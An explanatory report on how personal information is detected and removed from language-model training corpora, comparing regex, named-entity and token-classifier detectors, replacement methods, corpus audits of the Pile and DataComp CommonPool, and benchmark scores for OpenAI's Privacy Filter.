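# Removing personal information from pretraining data: accuracy, effects on language models, and privacy gained

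## How personal information is detected and replaced in training text

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from examples, most of which come from the web. Web pages contain people's names, email addresses, phone numbers and home towns, so the training text (the corpus) contains them too. Many developers therefore use software to find these details and delete or replace them before training, which is called scrubbing.

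Developers can scrub personal information from text before pretraining or before fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns of language and many facts from a large, varied corpus. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller set of text suited to a particular task. People can't read a pretraining corpus of trillions of words, so software has to make nearly every decision about what is personal in it.

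Developers remove personal information from training text partly because language models have reproduced email addresses and phone numbers from their training data (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *LLM-PBE*), and partly because data-protection law applies to training text. In June 2023, Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI to keep sensitive personal information out of its training data, or else delete or process it (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026, *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*). OpenAI also gives a policy reason, that its models should "learn about the world, not about private individuals".

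### What counts as personal information

Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that can identify a particular person, alone or in combination with other data. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, follow the usual division into two types. A direct identifier, such as a full name, an email address or a phone number, can identify someone by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a birth date, a postcode or an occupation, can do so only in combination with others. Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that gender, birth date and postal code together identify 63 to 87% of the US population. The division is not exact. *Man vs the machine* (2023) counts names as direct identifiers but notes that, unlike passport numbers, they are not unique.

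Most scrubbing tools look mainly for direct identifiers. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) reserves "anonymisation" for work that also masks quasi-identifiers, and calls the narrower job de-identification. By that standard, nearly every tool that scrubs training text only de-identifies it.

Legal definitions of PII also differ from those used by some detectors, so whether a scrubber has made a mistake depends on which definition it is meant to apply. Japanese law, as Minamoto and colleagues explain, protects personal information even when a newspaper or website has already published it, but does not cover the dead. Some detectors instead try not to flag information about public figures.

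### Finding the details

An invented paragraph shows how the main methods differ:

> Ruth Pellmore, a 58-year-old farrier in Ashcombe, retrained after hearing a speech by Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor. For the hoof stand she uses, write to r.pellmore@ashcombeforge.example and quote part number 2125550147.

The example text contains the names of a private person and a public figure, an email address and a ten-digit part number. The detections below were worked out by hand from the published design of each kind of tool.

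The oldest method is the regular expression, or regex, a pattern that matches any string with a given format. An email regex matches permitted characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name with a full stop in it, so it would match Pellmore's address. A US phone regex matches three digits, three digits and four digits, with optional brackets, dots or hyphens, so it would also match the part number.

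Developers add rules to catch such accidents, and Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) publish theirs in full in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. Their software discards a phone match if any of 22 warning terms, among them "isbn", "serial" and "patent", appears in the 20 characters before it. It then checks that the area code exists and that the next three digits are a valid exchange code. The invented part number passes because "part" is not on the list and 212 is a New York area code. Real corpora contain many such numbers. Subramani and colleagues give the example of 2147483647, the largest integer that many programs can store, which begins with a Dallas area code. Even with these rules, only about three in ten of their phone detections were actual phone numbers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes the same problem with ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

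Neither regex matches the two names, because names follow no fixed pattern. A developer could search for names from a list, but this would miss any name not on the list and would match ordinary words such as "rose" and "mark".

Finding names requires context, so the standard technique is named entity recognition (NER), in which a model trained on text with hand-labelled names marks the names of people, places and organisations in new text. The model uses clues such as capital letters and neighbouring words like "a 58-year-old farrier". A general NER model, such as the one in the widely used open-source library spaCy, should label both Ruth Pellmore and Angela Merkel as persons, because it has no separate labels for private and public people. NER is poorly suited to finding email addresses, so engineers often combine it with regexes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats Microsoft's Presidio as the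 typical hybrid, with pattern rules for structured details and an NER model, by default spaCy's, for names. The paper also tests a general language model instructed to list the PII in a passage.

Some detectors are token classifiers trained specifically on PII. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the classifier labels every token in a passage. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent classifier with eight categories of PII, including private person, private email, private phone and account number. In each category, a token can begin a stretch of PII, continue it, end it or make up the whole of it. This gives 32 labels, and a 33rd marks ordinary text. The model scores every label for each token, using the words on both sides. A decoding step then selects the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, in which, for example,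 a name cannot end before it has begun.

If each word in the invented paragraph is treated as one token, the classifier should label "Ruth" as the beginning of a private person and "Pellmore" as the end. It should not label Merkel, since the category covers only private people and the sentence states her former office. It should also use the words "part number" to avoid labeling the digits as a phone number. These results are not guaranteed. De Bourcy and colleagues list over-redaction of public entities among the model's known failures. In the sample email that OpenAI published with the model, the software masks a project file's reference number as an account number and a product launch date as a private date.

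| Text | Regex | NER | PII token classifier, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Pellmore | Missed | Person | Private person |
| Angela Merkel | Not matched | Person | Left in |
| r.pellmore@ashcombeforge.example | Email address | Missed | Private email |
| 2125550147 | Phone number (wrong) | Not a name | Left in |

None of these methods would normally remove "58-year-old", "farrier" or "Ashcombe" with the settings developers use for pretraining text. A general NER model can label places and dates, but masking all of them would remove much of the historical and geographical information in a corpus.

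### Replacing what the detector finds

Suppose a hybrid scrubber has flagged all four strings, mistakes included. The developer must then choose what to replace them with. This choice affects both what the model can learn and what a reader can work out from the scrubbed text.

Deletion simply closes the gap:

> , a 58-year-old farrier in Ashcombe, retrained after hearing a speech by , the former German chancellor. For the hoof stand she uses, write to and quote part number .

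Removing direct identifiers can also break a sentence's grammar. *PrivacyMind* (2023) gives the example of a sentence about a hospital visit that loses its subject, and warns that fine-tuning on such text can teach a model to write incoherently.

A placeholder, a fixed marker in place of each detail, keeps the sentence intact:

> [NAME], a 58-year-old farrier in Ashcombe, retrained after hearing a speech by [NAME], the former German chancellor. For the hoof stand she uses, write to [EMAIL] and quote part number [PHONE].

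A model can still learn from this text how such notices read and that farriers use hoof stands, but not who the former chancellor was. It also gets false evidence that part numbers are phone numbers, and it may learn to write "[EMAIL]" where an address belongs. Anyone who knows Ashcombe can probably still identify its 58-year-old farrier.

Placeholders vary in how much they disclose. Lukas and colleagues replace all personal information with [MASK], which hides even the type of the missing detail. They class typed tags such as [NAME] as a weaker form of scrubbing, along with consistent pseudonyms, which replace every mention of a person with the same code. Consistent codes let a model follow who did what through a long document, but they also let an attacker collect everything the corpus contains about a person. A single identifying sentence then reveals whom all of that information describes.

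A surrogate is a realistic invented value:

> Joan Whitcombe, a 58-year-old farrier in Ashcombe, retrained after hearing a speech by Peter Lindqvist, the former German chancellor. For the hoof stand she uses, write to j.whitcombe@post.example and quote part number 4045550182.

Text with surrogates reads like ordinary text, which is why *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, prefers them to tags such as [PERSON]. The toolkit keeps each invented name consistent within a sample but chooses new names for the next, so that nobody can link a person across samples. Surrogates also help when the detector misses a name, because a reader cannot easily tell the real name from the invented ones around it. In the Merkel example, however, the surrogate replaces a fact with a falsehood, whereas a placeholder would only withhold the fact. A model trained on enough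 such sentences could learn the falsehood.

An invented value must not belong to anyone. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a multilingual corpus, replaced real internet addresses with six that did not respond when contacted. Many pipelines use both tags and invented values. *StarCoder* (2023), which documents a model for writing computer code, used tags for names, emails, keys and passwords but invented values for internet addresses.

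The most drastic option is to remove the whole document. The model then learns nothing from the page about Pellmore, including quasi-identifiers, or about hoof stands or chancellors. Some pipelines do this only to pages with many personal details. The *Dolma* (2024) pipeline inserted placeholders in documents with five or fewer detections and removed documents with more. Under that rule, the invented paragraph would stay in the corpus with placeholders for the email address and the part number, but Ruth Pellmore's name would remain because the pipeline did not look for names.

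### What a model can give back

A personal detail that survives scrubbing does harm through the model only if someone can extract it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines the two ways researchers test whether extraction is possible. In these definitions, Gen(p) denotes the text a model produces when given the prompt p.

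A training string x is *extractably memorised* if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output x. It is *discoverably memorised* if the model outputs x when prompted with the exact words that preceded it in the training data.

Suppose the scrubber missed Ruth Pellmore's email address. The address is discoverably memorised if the model supplies it when a tester who has the original page types in everything up to "write to". It is extractably memorised if the model produces it for a stranger who has never seen the page, and who asks for a farrier's contact details or enters scraps of unrelated text. Extraction is closer to what an outsider could do, but discoverable memorisation is easier to measure because the tester knows the right prompt and answer. Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable memorisation as an upper bound on what attackers could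 extract, so a high rate of it does not mean that strangers can recover details at the same rate.

Someone who obtains scrubbed text such as "[MASK], a 58-year-old farrier in Ashcombe" can ask a model to fill in the missing name, an attack that Lukas and colleagues call reconstruction. A correct answer would have to be a guess if the scrubber caught every mention of Pellmore, but the model may have learned her name if the scrubber missed it on another page.

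### Measuring a detector

A detector can go wrong by leaving PII in or by taking harmless text out. Missed PII is a false negative (FN), and harmless text that the detector marks is a false positive (FP). PII that it marks correctly is a true positive (TP). Three measures follow, which de Bourcy and colleagues use in their standard form:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that really are PII.
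- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the PII present that the detector finds.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single score that is low whenever either of the others is low.

All three depend on what the people who labelled the test counted as PII. In the invented paragraph, a hybrid might flag all four strings, while a token classifier that works as intended would flag only Pellmore and her email address. The table shows how much their scores change between a definition that covers only private people's details and one that covers every name and contact detail.

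| Detector | Private people's details only | Every name and contact detail |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Precision 0.50, recall 1.00, F1 0.67 | Precision 0.75, recall 1.00, F1 0.86 |
| Token classifier | Precision 1.00, recall 1.00, F1 1.00 | Precision 1.00, recall 0.67, F1 0.80 |

The detectors are the same in both columns, but their ranking reverses when the definition changes from narrow to broad. Scores also depend on what the test counts. A detector that marks "Pellmore" but not "Ruth" gets partial credit if the test counts tokens, and none if it requires the exact span.

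Most detectors have a threshold that sets the balance between missing personal information and flagging other text by mistake. Lowering it raises recall and usually reduces precision. Minamoto and colleagues prioritized recall over precision when detecting medical histories and criminal records, because missing such a record was worse than a false positive. *GlotCC*, by contrast, leaves all phone numbers in because its regexes for them flagged too much other text.

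Precision also falls as PII becomes rarer, which matters for pretraining. Suppose a detector finds 95% of phone numbers and wrongly flags 1% of other ten-digit strings. On a test set where half the strings are phone numbers, its precision is 99%. On a corpus where one string in a thousand is a phone number, its precision is about 9%. Many PII tests consist of short passages written to contain personal details, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision on ordinary web text. Recall does not depend on rarity in this way, but it can also drop when the writing in a corpus differs from the test.

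### Why large pipelines rely on regexes

Context-aware detection adds little delay for a company that screens one document at a time. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four designs on a task that turns résumés into profiles. Regexes alone were by far the fastest but missed every name not known in advance. A hybrid of regexes and a light named-entity recognition model caught all the personal information in the test, taking a median of 13.48 milliseconds per document. This added 0.15% to the time of the language-model call that followed, and the paper reasonably concludes that the delay is worthwhile.

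Filtering a pretraining corpus involves no slower call that would mask the detector's delay, and the corpus may hold billions of documents. At 13.48 milliseconds each, a billion documents processed one after another would take 156 days. Larger detectors are slower. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) timed several on one graphics processor (GPU) with samples of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's Privacy Filter handled about 6 inputs a second, so a billion inputs would take roughly five years. Their own compact model handled about 60 a second, which would reduce the time to roughly six months. Their faster model detects twelve types of structured identifier, such as card and passport numbers, but not names.

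Detection can be spread over many machines, but using more machines costs more money. Minamoto and colleagues estimated how long it would take to check 184 million Japanese web texts for sensitive information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies would finish within a day on eight processor cores, while a neural one of the kind used for NER would need more than a month on eight GPUs. They had not optimised either classifier, and both judged whole documents instead of marking spans, so the gap is only a rough guide to the computation needed for scrubbing. *Dolma* called detectors like Presidio "impractical" for a corpus of its size and used regexes instead, accepting some loss of accuracy. Subramani and colleagues likewise call model-based tools "infeasibly slow" on pretraining corpora.

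That judgement about compute budgets is open to dispute. *StarCoder* ran a neural detector for personal information, including names, over all 815 gigabytes of its training data in 800 GPU-hours. Training the main model took 320,256 GPU-hours, so detection added about 0.25%. Dolma had 27.7 terabytes of web text after the first round of language filtering and deduplication. At StarCoder's rate, a neural pass over that text would take some 27,000 GPU-hours, about 8% of what StarCoder's training used. The comparison is loose, since one corpus is code and the other prose, but it suggests that the computation would be substantial but probably feasible. Some developers now use models to screen part of their data. For a collection of scientific PDFs, *Olmo 3* (2025) used a language model with 12 billion parameters to check the first page of every document, and removed the documents it judged too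 personal.

Regexes remain the usual choice for most web text, but a pipeline that matches only email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses misses names, the most common kind of PII. In an earlier analysis that Minamoto and colleagues cite, names made up 97.3% of the PII that Presidio detected in C4, a large web corpus, and 96.1% in the Pile, another widely used collection. These are raw detections, so they include Presidio's mistakes and many public figures, such as Merkel.

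## What builders of large corpora remove, and what audits find

Builders of open corpora usually publish their cleaning steps, including the kinds of personal information they tried to remove. These short lists cover email addresses and various kinds of numbers, but nearly all omit names.

### What open corpora document

Several large projects described their methods in 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss family of open models trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents eight terabytes of mainly English text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents about two trillion tokens of such text in many languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) presents a German collection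 of 155 billion tokens.

The table compares their practice with Dolma's and StarCoder's. IP addresses are numbers that identify machines on the internet, and IBANs are international bank account numbers.

| Corpus | Detector | Details replaced | Replacement | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Regexes | Email addresses, IP addresses, IBANs | Placeholders | Left in |
| Common Pile, training version | Regexes | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Placeholders | Left in |
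| Common Corpus | Presidio and added regexes | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, IBANs, web addresses | Realistic invented values | Left in |
| German Commons | Presidio and regexes | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, IBANs, credit card numbers, web addresses | Generic strings | Left in |
| Dolma | Regexes | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Placeholders, or removal of the document if it has more than five detections | Left in |
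| StarCoder (code) | Neural detector | Names, email addresses, keys, passwords, IP addresses | Tags, with invented values for IP addresses | Replaced |

The builders of Common Corpus and German Commons could also have used Presidio to remove names, but a model would then learn much less from these corpora, because much of the information in them concerns named people. Common Corpus, for example, contains all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, rewritten as lines such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". A model would learn almost nothing from that line if the name were masked.

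Contact details also survive more often than the table suggests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues left phone numbers in all of Apertus's text. They did no scrubbing of their own in mathematics and code, where patterns for detecting contact details often match harmless strings, so an email address in a code comment stays in unless an earlier curator removed it. Earlier curators may have scrubbed some files, since part of the code comes from StarCoder's dataset.

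Kandpal and colleagues distribute the Common Pile in a fairly raw state, so developers who use it have to remove personal information themselves. The researchers redacted the version on which they trained their own models, but even there the filter covered little of the source code, apart from text extracted from HTML files.

Gienapp and colleagues' checks for licences and PII together removed only 0.08% of the German Commons, and most of the PII was in web text and public procurement notices. The percentage is low partly because of the text's age. News and cultural works make up 82% of the tokens, much of it from the 18th to the 20th century, and the older texts predate email addresses. The percentage also measures the volume of text, and personal details take up very little space. Even so, 0.08% is more than 100 million tokens, although the licence checks account for an unknown part of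 that. Gienapp and colleagues describe their scrubbing as a surface-level change that gives limited protection.

Corpus builders remove some identifiers for reasons unrelated to privacy. *Matina* (Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad and colleagues, 2025) describes a Persian corpus that includes messages from Twitter, Telegram and the Iranian app Eitaa. Its builders used regexes to remove channel IDs and web addresses, which they considered irrelevant content. A channel ID can identify its owner as surely as an email address can, so the cleaning probably protected some people by accident. *Matina* also reports that the builders of ROOTS, a multilingual corpus from 2022, used regexes to remove email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and the standard list of identifiers to remove has barely changed since.

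Many builders document no scrubbing. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model, says that, to its developers' knowledge, no earlier work had explicitly described anonymisation as part of a training pipeline. StarCoder and Dolma had both documented this step years earlier, but the fact that specialists could miss them suggests that such descriptions are rare.

Names are easier to remove from code, where few of them matter to the content. *CIDR* (2026) describes a dataset of companies' source code. A neural NER model looks for the names of people and organisations, and lists supplied by the companies catch client names and project codenames. Within the code files, the software searches only comments and quoted text, so that the programs stay intact. It also rewrites the author names and email addresses stored in each project's history. If a final check finds a serious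 problem, the software withholds the whole project. That check cannot catch a name that every detector misses, and the NER model's F1 score is about 90%.

### What commercial developers disclose

The leading commercial laboratories publish far less. California's AB 2013 required developers to post a description of their training data by 1 January 2026, including whether it contains personal information, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025).

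OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted documents about their training data. The business news site PYMNTS reports that both companies acknowledge the data may include personal information. OpenAI adds that it takes steps to reduce the amount. Anthropic writes that text from the internet may incidentally contain personal information, and that it does not use this information to identify or target individuals.

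Outsiders cannot test these statements. The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that neither company identifies the specific datasets it used, and the law allows estimates and general descriptions. Goodwin expects other developers to follow these two disclosures when writing their own. Anyone can test OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but doing so does not show how thoroughly the company scrubbed its own training data. Even with a full description of the method, outsiders would need access to the data to count how many personal details the filters missed and how much harmless text they removed.

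### How many detections are right

The Pile is an open corpus, so Subramani and colleagues could check detections in it by hand. They compared their own detectors, R&R ("regexes and rules"), with the older regexes from *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD). The results matter beyond the Pile because Dolma's builders used the WIMBD detectors to scrub their corpus.

The researchers ran both sets of detectors over the whole Pile, then drew 250 detections of each type of detail from each set and judged whether each one was real. WIMBD covers email addresses, US phone numbers and IP addresses. R&R covers these too, and has a separate detector for North American phone numbers written with the country code +1. This made seven samples, or 1,750 detections in all. The researchers sampled from five kinds of text (academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous) so that the largest sources would not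 dominate the samples.

The R&R email pattern accepts a wider range of characters before the @ sign than the older one, and R&R adds a second IP pattern for the newer, longer form of IP address. R&R also rejects a phone match if another digit directly follows it, so that the detector doesn't take the first ten digits of a longer number. It also discards a phone or IP match if fewer than a tenth of the 50 characters before it are letters, since such a match is probably part of a block of numbers.

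R&R had higher precision than WIMBD in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered each type of personal detail in each kind of text. That count slightly overstates R&R's advantage, because WIMBD cannot match phone numbers with +1 and the researchers scored its precision there as zero, which presumably decided five of the 17. On ordinary US phone numbers, WIMBD's precision was close to zero, while R&R's averaged about 0.3. R&R was also significantly better on email addresses, but not on IP addresses. But only 483 of the 1,000 R&R detections in the sample were real.

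Subramani and colleagues used these precision figures and the total number of R&R detections to estimate how many real details the detectors had found in the Pile. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their numbers by subtraction and division.

| Type of detail | Detections | Expected real details | Expected mistakes | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 3,766,499 | 77% |
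| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 3,390,319 | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 997,530 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 143,339 | 17% |

A scrubber that replaced every ordinary phone detection would remove about 278,000 phone numbers and nearly a million other strings, between three and four for every real number. The 22% precision is lower than the average of 30%, presumably because detections were most often wrong in the kinds of text that had the most of them.

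The estimate is rough because it rests on 250 checked detections. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, putting the number of real phone numbers between 210,000 and 340,000. Even at the top of that range, most of the replacements would be wrong.

Most email detections, by contrast, are correct, and about 77 of every 100 replacements would remove a real address. But there are so many email detections that the mistaken ones still outnumber the mistaken phone detections by almost four to one. A developer who wants to limit damage to the text therefore has to consider the number of detections as well as their precision.

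The four detectors together are expected to make about 8.3 million mistakes in a corpus of 383 billion tokens, or one per 46,000 tokens. These mistakes would do little damage if spread evenly, but they are likely to cluster in text full of numbers, such as lists of software versions, which can look like IP addresses. Subramani and colleagues suggest switching detectors off in the parts of a corpus where they are most often wrong. Apertus similarly leaves mathematics and code unscrubbed.

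Under Dolma's five-detection limit, false positives can remove whole documents, such as a parts catalogue with six numbers that match the phone pattern. Since WIMBD's phone number precision was close to zero on the Pile, some of the documents that Dolma removed probably contained little personal information. The size of this effect is uncertain because Dolma consists largely of web pages, where real phone numbers may be more common than in the Pile's mixture of research papers, patents, code and web text.

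### Why audits rarely measure recall

An auditor can measure a detector's precision by checking only what it flagged, but measuring recall requires finding what it missed, which could be anywhere in the corpus. Subramani and colleagues did not try to measure recall. They explain that reading whole documents would take a large pool of annotators and expose the personal details to all of them.

Their counts show how large the task would be. The Pile contains about one confirmed phone number for every 1.4 million tokens. To come across 100 of them by reading documents at random, annotators would have to get through some 138 million tokens, or roughly 100 million words. At 250 words a minute, that is nearly 7,000 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. Email addresses are about 45 times as common, so finding 100 would take around 150 hours. A small team could therefore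 measure the recall of an email detector, but hardly that of a phone detector. (Both calculations somewhat overstate the effort, because they leave out the details that R&R missed.)

Names are so frequent that a few dozen documents are enough for a first estimate of how many a tool misses. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations in a pretraining corpus so that a model would learn fewer facts. It estimated the recall of its NER model at about 87% from 50 randomly chosen documents. The missed names were more likely to be rare. This is a serious weakness for privacy, because most private people appear in a corpus only rarely. It matters little for keeping facts out of a model, since few facts are attached to a rare name.

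Langlais and colleagues report one of the few recall figures for phone numbers. With default settings, Presidio caught only 55 to 60% of the Common Corpus texts that contained phone numbers, because people write them in so many formats. Adding regexes for more formats raised the rate to 85%.

The extra patterns reduced the number of missed texts by nearly two-thirds, but the software still missed about one text in seven. This figure counts texts, so it does not measure precision or the share of individual phone numbers the software caught. The Pile audit suggests that broader phone patterns will also match more harmless strings.

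Auditors can partly assess recall with less work by running a second detector. If only one detector finds a detail and a person confirms it, the other detector missed it. For instance, WIMBD's phone regex misses numbers with +1, and the R&R results suggest that the Pile contains about 29,000 of them. This method gives only a minimum number of misses, because it cannot count details that both detectors miss. In the Pile audit, both sets of detectors look only for North American phone formats, so they miss numbers from most of the world.

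### Personal details in a scraped image dataset

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) also used a second detector in its audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Developers use the dataset to train models that relate pictures to text. Its builders drew on Common Crawl, the web archive behind many text corpora, and released a table of image links and captions along with download software. The software fetches the images and, by default, blurs every face that an automatic detector has marked.

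In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items. They extracted text from the images with character-recognition software, ran Presidio on that text and the captions, and searched for keywords such as "resume" and "cover letter". Presidio often mistook random strings for identity or account numbers, so the researchers treated its detections only as leads and checked the images by eye.

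The identity documents they confirmed included credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. Some of the credit card images showed the holder's full name and the security code, and one of the passports belonged to a child. Presidio flagged government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and in the text in about 2,800 images, but it produces many false positives, so these figures are not a reliable count of real documents.

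The researchers' keyword search for CVs led to 3,634 images that they could download. Of these, 805 were legible CVs or cover letters that did not obviously belong to invented people. For 168 of the 805, the researchers found a public profile or news report that matched the document in at least three respects, such as job title, city and university. Scaling up to the full dataset gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 CVs of people with a confirmed online presence. The true number of CVs is probably much higher, because many real people have no public profile to match.

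Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool's face blurring by running Amazon's commercial face detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition marked a face in 1,445 images where CommonPool's detector had marked none. On inspection, 854 of these showed human faces, 357 showed drawings and 234 showed no face at all. If CommonPool's detector missed human faces in the same share of all 12.8 billion items, 0.85%, about 109 million images contain unblurred faces. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimate between 100 and 119 million.

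This total is a minimum, since it leaves out faces that both detectors missed. Most of the faces covered less than 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognise. The total is high largely because the dataset is so big. In the builders' own tests, their detector had found about 91% of faces, which would be a respectable result on a small collection.

Personal details also turned up in image metadata, which viewers don't normally see. Cameras and phones can store a photograph's location in the image file, and the download software copies this information into the dataset. Face blurring doesn't remove it. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The researchers examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, some with a full name.

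These counts do not apply directly to the text used to train language models. The details on a photographed passport enter a text corpus only if someone extracts the writing from the image, as some pipelines do with scanned PDFs. The audit also did not test text scrubbing, because CommonPool's main privacy measures were face blurring and a way for people to request removal, neither of which masks details in captions. The researchers analysed only English text, and 21.4% of the image links no longer worked.

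The CVs are more relevant to text corpora, since people also post them as web pages and PDFs. Of the 168 that the researchers matched to a person, 134 came from the image servers of Bing and Pinterest or from the document-sharing site SlideShare. Copies on such sites can outlast the original, so deleting a CV from a personal website may not keep it out of the next web crawl. Most of the 168 included a phone number, an email address and details of education, and 112 included a physical address. In a text version of such a CV, regexes like those used for the Common Pile, which are designed to remove phone numbers and email addresses, would leave the name, physical address, education and employment history.

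## Detector accuracy on labelled tests, by type of data and by language

Hand audits of a corpus seldom measure recall, but labelled benchmarks do so on a small scale. The people who build a benchmark first mark every personal detail in its texts, so a tester can count what a detector misses as well as what it flags by mistake.

Most benchmarks use invented text because publishing real personal details with labels would make them easier to exploit. Benchmark creators typically use a template or a language model to generate text, such as a support ticket or a medical question, around made-up names and numbers, so the labels are known from the start. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) warns that such text can lack the errors and ambiguity of real writing, which makes detectors seem more accurate than they are.

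### The OpenAI Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, the token classifier described earlier, on 22 April 2026. De Bourcy and colleagues list preparing text for model training among its uses. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 50 million of them on any one token because each of its eight layers sends the token to four of its 128 small subnetworks.

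Six of the filter's eight categories cover names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, and apply only when the detail identifies or belongs to a private person. The other two cover account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Users can adjust the decoding step so that the filter starts and extends redactions more readily, which raises recall and lowers precision, but they must fine-tune the model to change what counts as private. OpenAI has fine-tuned an internal version that labels public details separately, so that an official state residence, for example, counts as a public address.

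OpenAI tested the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six European languages from the AI4Privacy project. The filter's F1 was 0.960 when scored by token and 0.926 when scored by whole detail, such as a full name. After OpenAI corrected the benchmark's labels, these scores were 0.974 and 0.942.

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model, without fine-tuning it, on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and found much lower scores on most of them. A detection counted only if it began and ended at exactly the right characters. The table gives the model's F1 scores and those of three other detectors on the six English PII tests. GLiNER is a compact model that takes category names as input, so a user can add a category such as "passport number" without retraining it. GPT-4o is a general language model from 2024.

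| Test | Kind of text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | General | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Kiji | Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Nemotron-PII | General | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Gretel | Financial documents | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY medical | Medical consultations | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
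| SPY legal | Legal questions | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

The AI4Privacy row gives results for a sample of 2,000 texts from PII-Masking-300k, the dataset on which OpenAI reported a score of 0.926. OpenAI removed some doubtful labels before calculating even its uncorrected score, which probably explains part of the difference.

On most of the other PII tests, the filter found 70 to 85% of the labelled details, but its precision was only 31 to 54%. On the financial documents, precision was higher, at 64%, but recall was only 49%. Uppala attributes the low recall to the filter finding formatted account numbers but missing details in running prose, such as employers' names.

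### How labels and scoring rules change the results

Many apparent mistakes on SPY are disagreements about what to label. De Bourcy and colleagues explain that SPY's builders labelled only details about the person asking the question. If a patient gives a relative's phone number, flagging it lowers a detector's precision, although most privacy policies would protect the relative too. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number, which lower recall.

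Fine-tuning shows that much of the low score comes from these conventions. Training on 1% of SPY's training texts raised the filter's token F1 on SPY from 0.545 to 0.879, and training on 10% raised it to 0.962. The filter could evidently find the details once it had learned which ones counted in the test. In Uppala's results, however, a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, reached only 0.477 on the medical part after fine-tuning on 3,592 texts. Neither paper explains the gap, and the difference between counting tokens and counting whole details may not fully account for it.

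*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) required both the exact boundaries and the right category, and reported an average F1 of only 0.373 for the same filter on 200 SPY texts. The unmodified filter therefore scores about 0.55, 0.46 or 0.37 on SPY, depending mainly on how strictly the tester matches its output to the labels.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a synthetic benchmark with 51 types of personal detail in 25 languages, and scores the same output under two matching rules. The filter's F1 was 0.512 when any overlap with a detail of the same type counted, but 0.171 when the boundaries had to match exactly, which put it behind GLiNER at 0.293. For scrubbing, how much a boundary error matters depends on whether it removes too much or too little. Removing "Dr Ruth Pellmore" instead of "Ruth Pellmore" does almost no harm, whereas removing only "Ruth"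 leaves the surname in the corpus. Both errors count as failures under exact matching and as successes under overlap matching.

Labels can also be wrong. To correct PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI started with details that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled. A language model reviewed each one in context and judged about 10,000 to be real PII. Human reviewers checked 100 of those judgements and agreed with all of them. OpenAI then stopped counting these detections as errors, which raised token precision from 0.940 to 0.968.

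This procedure could only raise the filter's score, because it did not include a search for personal details that both the filter and the original labels had missed. Counting those details as misses would lower recall, so the corrected recall of 0.981 is less trustworthy than the corrected precision.

Hsu and Berlin avoided that bias by relabelling a later AI4Privacy dataset without looking at any detector's output. They wrote a detailed definition of each category and had a language model apply it to every text. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59 to 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. For example, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was originally labelled as containing a passport number, though nothing in the sentence indicates one. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54% of the examples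 that were positive under both sets of labels, but in only 0.24% of those that were positive only under the original labels.

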